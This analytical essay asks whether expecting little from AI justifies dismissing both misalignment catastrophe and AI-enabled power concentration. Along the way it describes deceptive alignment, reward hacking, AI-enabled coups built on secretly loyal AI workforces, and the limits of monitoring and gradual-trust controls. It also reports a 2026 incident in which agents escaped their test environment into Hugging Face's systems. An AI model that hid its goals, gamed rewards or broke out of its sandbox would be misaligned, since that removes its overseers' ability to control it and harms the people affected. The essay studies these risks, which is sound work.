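# Do low expectations of AI justify dismissing both AI misalignment and AI-enabled power concentration?

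## The two feared outcomes and the people who expect less from AI

People who fear a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually have one of two outcomes in mind. Either humans permanently lose control of AI systems, or a few people use obedient systems to take lasting power over everyone else. Many others set both fears aside because they expect less from AI. They think that progress will stall, that advanced AI is decades away, or that AI will spread through society as slowly as electricity did.

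The argument intensified in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of chatbot companies, reproduced both statements in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) and told readers not to worry about that scenario. In November, six researchers went further in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026). They called it "baseless" to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon and said any rational estimate of the chance of doom should be "minuscule". Some people use "AGI" to mean AI with a humanlike range of mental abilities, while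 others use it to mean AI that can do most economically valuable work.

### The two catastrophes

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define a misaligned AI system as one that acts against the intent of its developer or user. The definition comes from "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They distinguish misalignment from misuse, which requires a person with bad intentions, and from accidents, in which the system fails to work as designed. A misaligned system does work as designed, but it acts against someone's intent because nobody managed to specify completely and correctly what they wanted.

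Most misalignment is minor, such as a chatbot that abuses its users. In a misalignment catastrophe, AI systems pursue goals their developers and users did not intend, and humanity permanently loses control or suffers comparable harm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) uses "loss of control" more loosely, to mean that models stray so far outside their authorized limits that a human operator can no longer prevent or contain the results. A company could lose control of a model in that sense and regain it within days, whereas a misalignment catastrophe must be permanent and large in scale.

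The usual illustration of misalignment is the paperclip maximizer. Someone gives a very capable system the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The system takes the goal literally and acquires influence and resources because they help it make more. Eventually it turns the things people need to stay alive into paperclips, which nobody wanted. In a less cartoonish version, the system hides its real goal. It behaves well through testing and early deployment, and acts on that goal only once it has enough power that no one can stop it. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, and Narayanan and Kapoor grant that leading models have already shown some deceptive behavior.

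Extreme power concentration here means that a very small group of people gains lasting, unchecked power over everyone else with the help of AI. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers, gives a detailed, explicitly fictional scenario. In 2029 an American company, Apex AI, builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists, and its models start improving very fast. Rivals, some of them Chinese, are only months behind. Alarmed, the US government puts all American AI development under a classified Oversight Council. Apex secures three of the council's nine seats and supplies its security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

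By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue and unemployment is rising. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and a competitor combined control of 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's models forecast economic collapse and a Chinese lead if the president goes ahead, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Those models run on Apex's architecture and bias their advice in Apex's favor, too subtly for weaker models to detect. By 2035 the executives control the systems behind nearly every channel of information, from personal AI advisers to government briefings, so they don't need to seize the council outright, although they could.

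Every AI system in that story works for its makers, unlike the one in the paperclip scenario, but most of humanity ends up with no say in either case. 80,000 Hours also sets a high threshold for power concentration. It would not count a coup against a single government, since no single government today makes all the important decisions.

Ordinary power concentration means more market power, surveillance or executive power of familiar kinds, which people can still resist or reverse. It is already common. 80,000 Hours says that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections and that the three richest men hold around $1 trillion, but also notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor briefly mention the possibility that one company's AI agent comes to control almost every consumer device.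 A fault in it could destroy data on a catastrophic scale, and they regard the concentration as a bigger problem than the accident. Still, a competition authority could split the company, customers could leave, and a legislature could act. The Apex merger also looks like ordinary concentration until the president gives way. It stops being ordinary when the people who might object can no longer find out what is happening.

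### Three ways of expecting less

Each low expectation of AI is relative to a benchmark, transformative capability, which is the ability to do nearly all the work people now do in producing, governing and fighting, at least as well as top human experts. A capability ceiling is the expectation that AI will stop well short of that benchmark. A long delay is the expectation that AI will reach it, but only after decades. Slow adoption is instead the expectation that AI may become very capable, perhaps soon, but will change society only as fast as people and institutions can put it to use.

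Writers on AI often conflate three views, sometimes under the single word "skeptic": that AI's abilities have a low ceiling, that advanced AI is a long way off, and that people will be slow to adopt it. The views differ in what would refute them. A model that did the work of a top scientist next year would refute the first two but not the third.

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, come closest to arguing that AI has a ceiling. In September 2026, with Coxon's warning still in the news, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, repeated a claim from Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con* that doomers and boosters both believe AI is inevitable and will be autonomous and powerful. Bender and Hanna reject that belief. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term itself has never referred to a coherent set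 of technologies. In Bender's account, the researchers who coined it in a 1950s grant proposal needed a label that would appeal to a funder, and they built on an unfounded assumption that learning and intelligence are computable. Today the label covers protein-structure prediction, chess programs, machine translation and text generators, and lumping them together helps promote the idea of one machine that can do everything.

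If that is right, there is no single "AI" whose capability could rise to a given level. But how capable particular systems will become remains an open question, because products sold under a confused label can still keep getting better at the work people pay for.

Bender and colleagues consider the evidence for the doomers' misalignment scenarios thin, and would even call it nonexistent. But they do worry about power. They describe the doom story as ultimately Big Tech's own narrative, and their reading list includes books on tech oligarchy and on the ties between AI and fascism. Their concern is the power of firms and political movements that exist now, which does not depend on AI having transformative capabilities.

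Some people expect a limit only on large language models, the text-trained systems behind current chatbots and agents. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that these models work by statistical approximation, and that high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, do not amount to the flexibility that general intelligence requires. Marcus does not extend this limit to AI as a whole, so it would only delay the field. At a summit in December 2025, he said that language models would probably never deliver the revolution their developers promised, but that AGI could (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025).

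So Marcus belongs with those who expect a long delay. In the September 2026 piece, Marcus does not believe that machines are trying to take over, now or "anytime soon", and says they are not superintelligent yet, "though presumably true eventually". Marcus still worries about misbehaving AI, and told the Axios audience that nobody can really align language models. In October, after press reports of an incident involving Anthropic's agents, Marcus (2026) compared such agents to a car with defective brakes in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*. In November, Marcus (2026) wrote in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that the models remain unreliable and may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested.

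Marcus also doubts extinction for a reason that would hold even if AGI arrived soon. Marcus argues that even if machines had superintelligence and a motive, someone would still have to explain how the two would lead to the annihilation of the whole species, and has never seen anyone do it well. This objection applies only to extinction, and people could lose control permanently without dying out. Marcus calls the concentration of power highly dangerous in itself and blames the doomers for contributing to it, arguing that each new warning of doom brings the leading companies more investment.

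Hattiangadi and colleagues give the clearest example of dismissing misalignment because AGI is not near. They respond to a paper by Alan Chan and others, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, which predicts that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028 and then improve explosively. Hattiangadi and colleagues answer that progress could stall on model architecture, hardware design, data or training environments, or could depend on discoveries in cognitive science that nobody has made. They say that no one can give a roadmap to AGI because no one knows how to build it, and that the ability to write and debug code is hardly evidence that machines will work it out by themselves.

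These are fair points against confidence that AGI will arrive by 2028, but they don't support the article's conclusion. The article says the bottlenecks make imminent AGI "highly uncertain", then a few sentences later calls the chance of doom "vanishingly slim". Uncertainty about how to build AGI is a weak reason for near-certainty that nobody will build it soon. The article also gives no date for its estimate. The warnings it responds to concern this decade, and an argument that AGI won't arrive by 2030 doesn't show that it won't arrive by 2050.

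Hattiangadi and colleagues also deny that the best-known incident of 2026 supports the fear. In July, OpenAI's agents, set to work on a hacking benchmark, broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hattiangadi and colleagues call this "reward hacking", the performance of a task in a way its designers did not intend. They blame OpenAI, which had trained the models to persist, removed many safeguards and left them running for weeks with too little supervision. They argue that the models have no intentions, so nobody should say they went rogue. They may be right about intentions, but under the definition of misalignment a system only has to act against the intent of its developer or user, whether or not it has intentions of its own. The episode was therefore misalignment, though well short of catastrophe, and Marcus wants the products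 recalled because of the same run of incidents. Hattiangadi and colleagues worry more about climate change, which the energy demands of the AI race could hasten.

Some AI researchers also expected long delays in a 2023 survey that 80,000 Hours cites. Respondents gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047, but they gave the same chance for all human occupations only by 2116. Because occupations consist of tasks, the 69-year gap is better evidence that such forecasts are unstable than of when automation will happen.

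### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" is the most developed statement of the slow-adoption view, but readers often misunderstand it because of the word "normal". The essay counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies. It rejects the view of AI as something like a separate species that shapes the future itself.

They base their argument on a sequence of four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products and applications. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use one of them. Diffusion is the wider spread of that use through society, which may require new kinds of organization, new norms and new laws if the technology is disruptive enough. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a laboratory can make a sudden advance in invention without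 much immediate effect on diffusion.

People who expect less from AI use electrification as their model case. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, dynamos were widespread but had no visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners had replaced their steam engines with electric ones but kept the old buildings, and they gained little. The gains came when they redesigned their factories around the production line, which in turn changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

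Narayanan (2026) applied the same stages to software engineering in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul that July. Models are improving rapidly, and coding agents are the product that makes this improvement usable. In early adoption, programmers began by letting the agents improvise and have since found more disciplined ways to work with them. In the last stage, which the keynote calls adaptation, the industry reorganizes, which might mean that firms write their own software instead of buying it. Narayanan expects that to take decades and says it has not really started, even in a field that took up AI early.

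None of this requires AI to be weak. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay accepts that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. Narayanan told the Seoul audience, "We're not AI skeptics," and agreed with one reading of the claim that AGI is already here. On that reading, existing models could transform the economy without further improvement, once people have dealt with reliability, regulation and the undocumented knowledge inside organizations.

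The view does include some lower expectations of AI, but they concern particular tasks and abilities rather than AI's capabilities in general. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading anyone to act against their own interest, because they think human performance at these tasks is already close to the limit. Narayanan also thinks humanlike creativity is a long way off, though he presents his reasons as hypotheses that need testing.

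It is less clear whether the framework would hold under recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) said their thesis held even then, since many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system. By July 2026 Narayanan was calling the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still maintains in the keynote that no laboratory milestone will put everyone out of work overnight, but he now treats recursive self-improvement as a condition under which the framework could fail, although he and Kapoor had earlier said their thesis covered it.

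Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss, meaning that the real risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true odds were either zero or one, and better measurements resolved the matter. The chance of nuclear war is different, because further observation is unlikely to settle it. Calling misalignment speculative in this sense is a reason to investigate it rather than dismiss it.

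"AI as Normal Technology" lists concentration of power among large-scale social harms, along with mass surveillance, democratic backsliding and support for authoritarian rule. The paper argues that if AI is a normal technology, these harms become far more important than the catastrophic ones. It also considers them unlikely to be existential, so its concern is mostly with ordinary power concentration. It explicitly excludes military AI, so its analysis doesn't cover the systems that someone planning to seize a state would most want. In a keynote, co-author Arvind Narayanan argues that a future in which AI owns and runs companies and hires and fires people would be dystopian whether or not the AI is aligned.

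The philosopher Gus Skorburg holds a similar position. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, contrasts language-model agents with Waymo's driverless taxis, which spent more than a decade becoming reliable inside small, sunny, well-mapped districts before opening to the public. Companies release agents while they are very capable but still unreliable. Skorburg thinks this gap between capability and reliability guards against a sudden AI takeover "for now, anyway". Skorburg expects the gap to close, mostly because people will rebuild their work around what AI can do. That rebuilding worries Skorburg more than any AI rebellion.

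Bender, Hanna, Marcus, Narayanan and Kapoor all treat concentrated power as a real danger, whatever they think of misalignment. Anyone who uses their forecasts to dismiss both risks is drawing an inference that they do not draw. Whether that inference is sound depends on which of the three expectations, if true, would justify dismissing which risk. Dismissing a risk means judging it too improbable to deserve effort now. The question assumes each expectation is true because someone can be right that AI will disappoint and still be wrong about which risks can therefore be dismissed.

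## Why both risks fall if transformative AI does not arrive

People who expect AI to disappoint have a good reason to worry less about both misalignment and AI-enabled power concentration. The usual arguments for both risks assume that transformative AI will arrive, and if it doesn't, most of each argument fails.

### One first premise, two endings

The arguments for a misalignment catastrophe and for an AI-enabled coup both begin with people building AI that outperforms them. In its shortest form, the misalignment argument then says that the AI has goals people did not intend, seeks power to pursue them, and takes power for itself. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group that relies on AI in place of human supporters. In that argument, the group controls the AI, which takes power to serve the group's goals rather than its own.

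Longer versions keep the overlap. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, spelled out the misalignment case in six premises about the period to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands how power works, and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
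4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Their efforts add up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe.

Each premise assumes the ones before it, so the argument fails if the first is false. Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises hold at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% a year later. Both figures exclude any risk that remains if the first premise is false.

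Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the most detailed treatment of AI-enabled power concentration, assumes almost the same AI capabilities as Carlsmith's argument about misalignment. Carlsmith's examples of tasks that bring power are scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and strategy in business, war and politics. Forethought lists weapons development, control of military systems, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber offense. The report says explicitly that AI would add little to the ordinary risk of a coup without "capabilities far beyond those we see today", meaning those of April 2025, when it was published. Each of its three risk factors (AI workforces loyal to one leader, secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the best systems) depends on such capabilities.

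Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse. To replace them, a ruler would need AI labor that is both skilled and plentiful. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run between 1 and 10 billion copies of a human-level system, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain. Since the copies would work about five times as many hours as people do, they would supply the labor of 5 to 50 billion workers. Whoever commanded that workforce would not need other people's consent, and neither would the AI systems themselves if they had their own goals. 80,000 Hours likewise notes in its profile of power concentration that some of the dynamics that could let misaligned systems seize power could also let the humans controlling AI do so.

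The two arguments differ at the second step, and optimism about one risk does not carry over to the other. A company that learns to make AI do exactly what its operators want has removed much of the misalignment risk, but it has also given those operators the obedient workforce that a coup requires. Both outcomes can also occur in sequence, as in Forethought's scenario where plotters unwittingly use deceptive AI systems to seize power, then lose it to those systems. Simply adding the two probabilities would count such a scenario twice.

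Both arguments also need somewhat less than transformative capability. Carlsmith's argument requires only that AI beat the best humans at "some set of tasks". In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that superintelligence may be unnecessary, because millions of roughly human-level AIs in charge of large parts of the economy and of weapons systems could be enough. A skeptic may be right that AI will never do everything a person can do, but to deny the first premise they would have to deny that AI will outdo experts at the few things that win power.

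### What the arithmetic shows

A short formula separates the part of each risk that depends on transformative capability from the part that doesn't. Let T stand for the arrival of transformative capability within a stated period, such as the years to 2040. Then, for either catastrophe over the same period:

P(risk) = P(T) × P(risk | T) + P(not T) × P(risk | not T)

P(T) is the chance that transformative capability arrives in time, and P(not T) is the chance that it doesn't, so the two add up to 1. P(risk | T) is the chance of the catastrophe if the capability arrives, and P(risk | not T), the residual risk, is the chance if it doesn't. Because the threshold for transformative capability is so high, the residual risk includes any catastrophe that narrower systems might cause.

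The three low expectations affect the formula differently. A capability ceiling lowers P(T) for every period, while a long delay lowers it only for periods that end soon. Slow adoption need not lower P(T), since it concerns what people do with a capability once it exists. If it reduces the danger, it does so mainly by lowering P(risk | T).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a misalignment catastrophe and extreme power concentration each have a 10% chance of happening if transformative AI arrives. If it does not arrive, the chance falls to 0.01% for misalignment and 2% for extreme power concentration.

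| | Misalignment catastrophe | Extreme power concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Risk given T | 10% | 10% |
| Residual risk | 0.01% | 2% |
| Total for a skeptic, P(T) = 5% | about 0.5% | about 2.4% |
| Total for a believer, P(T) = 60% | about 6.0% | about 6.8% |

The skeptic sees a 5% chance of transformative AI and a 10% chance of each outcome if it arrives, which contributes 0.5% to each risk. The 95% chance that it does not arrive adds about 0.01% for misalignment and 1.9% for concentration. The skeptic therefore considers concentration nearly five times as likely as misalignment, while the believer considers them about equally likely. Moving from the believer's view to the skeptic's cuts the misalignment risk about twelvefold and the concentration risk less than threefold. Someone certain that transformative AI would not arrive in the period would still put the risk of extreme concentration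 at 2%.

If both residuals are set to zero, the skeptic's risks become 0.5% each and the believer's become 6% each. Both risks are then proportional to P(T), so they fall together and their ratio stays at 1. If misalignment were twice as likely as concentration given T, it would be twice as likely for both the skeptic and the believer.

Low expectations of AI are therefore a reason to lower estimates of both risks, but they favor one over the other only if more of that risk would remain without transformative AI. Someone who says that AI will disappoint, so people should worry about oligarchs instead of rogue machines, is assuming that oligarchs depend less on transformative AI than rogue machines do. That may well be true, but it needs its own evidence. Dismissing both risks on the same grounds assumes that both would be close to zero without transformative AI.

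Much of the public disagreement is about P(T), the probability that transformative AI arrives. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, is a November 2025 joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three writers of "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI automates AI research and then transforms the world within a few years. The two sides agreed that if strong AGI came into use within a decade, things would "not be normal at all". By strong AGI they meant systems that can do virtually everything top humans do, but faster and cheaper. The three "AI 2027" writers gave median dates for it of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

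They also disagree about P(risk | T). In the same statement, Narayanan and Kapoor hold that people can manage AI systems with other controls even where alignment fails, while the "AI 2027" team expects those controls to fail against strong AGI. Most published figures don't show which term a disagreement concerns, because people quote a single "p(doom)", their personal probability that AI ends in existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that each such figure blends judgments about timing, alignment and governance, and that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the total into four components and reports no known expert estimates for any of them. Two people might both say 10%, one because they think AI is certain to become transformative and will probably go well, the other because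 they think it probably won't become transformative but would be fatal if it did. Low expectations of AI are an objection to the first person's estimate but are already part of the second's.

### From "unlikely" to "dismissed"

The skeptic in the example still estimates a 1-in-200 chance of a misalignment catastrophe, which few people would ignore if they believed it. How low P(T) must be to justify dismissing misalignment depends on the smallest risk a person takes seriously. Someone who dismisses any risk below 1 in 1,000, and who puts the risk given T at 10%, would need a P(T) below about 1%. They could not dismiss concentration however low they put P(T), because its residual risk alone is twenty times their limit.

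Cappelen and colleagues reach a similar result by a different method. They name four ways humanity might survive: the science proves too hard, people ban the research, powerful AI turns out to have harmless goals, or people reliably detect and disable AI systems with harmful ones. Destruction, which for them includes a lasting loss of human autonomy, requires all four to fail, so they multiply the chances of failure. If each has an even chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 6.25%. Someone who is 80% confident of a plateau, whether from hard science or a ban, must still be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work without one to keep the total risk no higher than 5%.

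This calculation checks whether a person's beliefs are consistent. It doesn't measure the danger, because the inputs are guesses, and multiplying guesses magnifies disagreement. Someone who gives each safeguard a 90% chance of working gets a risk of 1 in 10,000, while someone who gives each 10% gets 66%. The time horizon also matters, because the paper considers the next few thousand years. Being 80% confident that AI will plateau for that long is a much stronger claim than expecting a decade of slow progress. Two common reasons for expecting a plateau, the shortage of human data and the need for new architectures, may matter more over decades than over millennia, according to the paper.

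An older example shows how quickly evidence for a plateau can become outdated. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, published in 2025, reported an apparent recognition in the industry that larger training runs had "hit a wall". As a sign of this, it cited OpenAI's release of its GPT-5 project as the more modest GPT-4.5. Models have improved a great deal since. Even if larger training runs had stopped producing gains, that would have shown the limits of one method over a year or two, which is a weak basis for putting P(T) at 1% for the coming decades.

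The normal-technology view doesn't supply such a low figure either. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say that they aim to describe the median outcome and have not tried to quantify probabilities. Dismissing the risk requires knowing how likely AI is to develop much faster than expected, which a median doesn't show. Two people could both give 2090 as their median date for transformative capability, while one gives it a 1% chance of arriving by 2040 and the other gives it 20%. Only the first would have grounds to dismiss the risk before 2040.

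*AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labor market will be unrecognizable in 2035. But it argues that the question that matters is whether AI might change human life more than any earlier technology.

People who expect fast AI progress have to consider that it could be slow. *My AI Opinions* gives some probability to transformative AI arriving after 2045, partly from a residual worry about being "fundamentally wrong about everything" and partly because some smart people see AI as a normal technology. A skeptic who reasoned the same way would give some probability to an early arrival. Narayanan and Kapoor do leave room for this. The joint statement in Asterisk quotes them admitting that "our whole thesis might be wrong".

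For people who expect a long delay, the risk estimate depends heavily on the period it covers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone puts P(T) at 5% by 2035 and 70% by 2100. With a 10% risk of each catastrophe given T, the contribution to each is 0.5% by 2035 and 7% by 2100. The delay postpones most of the risk but doesn't remove it. Carlsmith chose 2070 so that many readers could expect to live to see the answer, and says the main arguments don't require the systems to arrive in any particular period.

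The AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2027", makes this point in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The group says it could not get the pair to commit to a date, but guesses from a comparison with industrialization and electrification that they have a gap of 50 to 100 years in mind. It then asks what people should do about a crisis 25, 50, 100 or 200 years away, and answers by pointing to climate change, the US federal debt, antibiotic resistance and the housing shortage, all problems that people now wish earlier generations had tackled sooner.

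Those examples make the argument look a little stronger than it is. Decades ago people could already see bacteria becoming resistant and debts growing, but nobody can examine an AI system of 2090 today. Narayanan and Kapoor make the opposing case in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, arguing that at the start of the Industrial Revolution it would have been useful to prepare for an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity. The AI Futures Project concedes that distant risks are harder to foresee and prevent, and that people should discount them accordingly.

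A long delay is a fair reason to put off specialized defenses against systems nobody can yet describe, but a poor one to put off general preparation that takes few resources. A skeptic might hope that the extra decades will lower P(risk | T) by giving researchers time to solve the problem, but that only happens if somebody works on it in the meantime.

### Whether a skeptic can do without probabilities

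Narayanan and Kapoor would object to most of this arithmetic. In an earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that forecasters have no sound basis for such numbers. A car insurer can count accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past cases similar to extinction by AI. The comparisons people have tried instead, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, don't help forecasters judge whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or keep control of it. Nobody has seen a very large asteroid hit the Earth, but astronomers can estimate the risk because they have a physical model and can extrapolate from thousands of smaller impacts. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and politics. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

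These judgments differ enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people trained in methods that improve forecasts) spent months trying to change each other's minds about risks such as extinction from AI by 2100. The median AI expert put that risk at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, at least a hundred times what the lowest quarter of superforecasters said. Few participants changed their minds.

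Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show that track records can't settle who is right. One forecaster always gives the true probability of an event. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, and so exaggerates the probability of every rarer danger, sometimes by a factor of thousands. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this floor changes only one forecast in a hundred. Under a standard logarithmic scoring rule, the forecasters' scores differ by an average of around one ten-thousandth of a point. Each would have to make something like a hundred million forecasts before a difference that small could be distinguished from luck, or about a trillion under the Brier score, another common rule.

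This is a strong case against treating any particular figure as a measurement, including the 10% in the invented example. But it also counts against dismissal, because calling a risk too improbable to deserve effort is also a claim about a rare event with no reference class or model behind it, and a figure of 0.001% is no easier to justify than 3%.

Two readers raised related problems in comments on the essay. One asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restricting AI would increase existential risk, as they claim, if forecasts in this area are so unreliable. The other pointed out that estimates of asteroid risk leave out human efforts to deflect the asteroid. A near-zero figure that assumed success would be no reason to stop preparing. The reader argued that AI risk can't be separated from safety efforts in this way, because making a system do what its users want is part of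 building a good product, and concluded that AI risk probabilities are useless. A skeptic's low figure for P(risk | T) has the same problem if it assumes that someone else will do the safety work.

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly escape the objection because they do not argue for dismissal. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and still help if the risk is negligible. They oppose using these estimates to restrict people's freedom because they think a liberal state should not do so on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They put the burden of proof on those who call for restrictions, so they leave aside ways forecasters might underestimate the risk. That rule is defensible for coercion, but it gives no reason to forgo incident reporting or funding for research on risks, both of which the Knight First Amendment Institute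 essay recommends.

The AI Futures Project suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor come closer to dismissing the risks. Their category of "speculative" risk covers dangers whose true probability may be zero, and the Project reads it as a suggestion that policymakers should look elsewhere. It warns against acting "as if you're certain that it's safe" merely because you are very uncertain. It recalls that in March 2020 some commentators thought a global pandemic too speculative to worry about because it depended on unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread. It also denies that nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as non-speculative, is different in kind. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%.

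The pandemic comparison is weaker than it looks, because forecasters in March 2020 had case counts to extrapolate and earlier pandemics to compare, while forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither. The nuclear estimates also differ by much less than the hundredfold gap in the extinction tournament, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the AI estimates are less reliable. But less reliable estimates are a reason to be more uncertain, which leaves more room for catastrophic outcomes.

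A skeptic can rank the two catastrophes without precise figures if they are about equally likely given T. The gap between their overall probabilities is then P(not T) multiplied by the difference in their residuals, so the one with the larger residual is more likely unless T is certain. The skeptic only has to judge which catastrophe could more easily happen without transformative AI.

The lack of reference classes is also less of a problem when estimating how much risk of power concentration would remain without transformative AI. Coups, stolen elections and entrenched dictatorships have happened many times, although none gave a small group lasting power over everyone else. The only precedents for misalignment are small incidents such as the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

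## How slow adoption is meant to keep AI systems under control

Someone who expects slow adoption can accept that transformative AI is coming and still think a misalignment catastrophe is unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, argue that P(risk | T) is small without disputing P(T). They count on people to decide slowly how much an AI system can do in the world, rather than on AI staying weak or anyone solving alignment.

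### From capability to power

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. A model that could run a bank is very capable, but it has no power over any bank until somebody connects it to the accounts. They point out that modern humans are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but can change the planet's climate because they have better tools and more knowledge.

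The fear of losing control is that rising capability will give AI systems more and more power, and that systems with enough power will escape human control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can stop increasingly capable systems from gaining power. They work on alignment instead, so that very powerful systems will at least not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep capable systems from getting enough power to cause a catastrophe.

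"AI as Normal Technology" argues that people can keep AI systems under control because organizations give larger responsibilities to systems that have already proved reliable in smaller ones. For example, a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible might take the order literally and ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would promptly shut it down and redesign it, so a system with that flaw would never get as far as running a factory.

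Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Developers needed more than two decades because each expansion onto real roads had to wait until the previous one looked safe. Carelessness also cost companies money. Cruise lost its license and fell behind the more cautious Waymo, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss social media, where competition pushed companies toward feeds run by recommendation algorithms and regulators were slow to act. Market pressure for safety depends on whether anyone can trace the harm to its source. People can usually trace a car crash to the car, but researchers still argue about what the feeds did.

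Once a system has real responsibilities, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on other controls. They would neither leave safety decisions to the AI itself nor have a person approve every action, since they expect that person either to approve actions without scrutiny or to lose out to a less careful competitor. Instead, auditors can test a system before and during its use, and monitors can alert people when it strays from expected behavior. Engineers can limit the system to the data and tools its task requires (a computer security rule called "least privilege"), make its actions reversible, or install circuit breakers like those that financial markets adopted after the Flash Crash of 2010. Other defenses are outside the AI system, such as a well-secured server that resists intrusion by both criminals and misaligned agents.

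All this requires supervisors who can keep up with the AI systems they supervise. Narayanan and Kapoor think supervisors can, because they will have AI too. They concede that in chess a human partner can now do little better than defer to the machine, but they attribute this to the human's lack of speed and think few real tasks depend on speed in that way. When a task does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast part and people control the rest.

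A system that behaves well in order to gain power is harder to deal with. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to look for deception, and layer several defenses against it. These methods offer real advantages, but promoting systems gradually, based on their record in lesser roles, adds little. It protects people very well against clumsy misalignment, such as that of a literal-minded paperclip maximizer, but hardly at all against a system that patiently hides its aims. Suppose, for illustration, that of 100 candidate systems 70 are sound, 29 are misaligned in clumsy ways, and one is misaligned and hides it. Years of trial use catch 95% of the clumsy ones and miss the deceptive one. Among the systems that remain, the misaligned share falls from 30% to about 3.4%, but the deceptive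 system's share rises from 1% to about 1.4%, so it now accounts for about two-fifths of the remaining misaligned systems.

### Why they call the risk speculative

Narayanan and Kapoor compare catastrophic misalignment to an asteroid whose path astronomers have not yet measured. One unknown is whether anybody would hand consequential decisions to an unproven AI system, which they doubt. Another is whether developers will build real-world agents by training them to maximize a single score over a long period. That method is notorious for producing misaligned behavior. In a boat-racing game, an agent trained this way learned to circle forever, hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such agents to be more useless than dangerous in open-ended settings. If they are right on both counts, the true risk of a paperclip scenario may be zero, and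 research can help find out whether it is.

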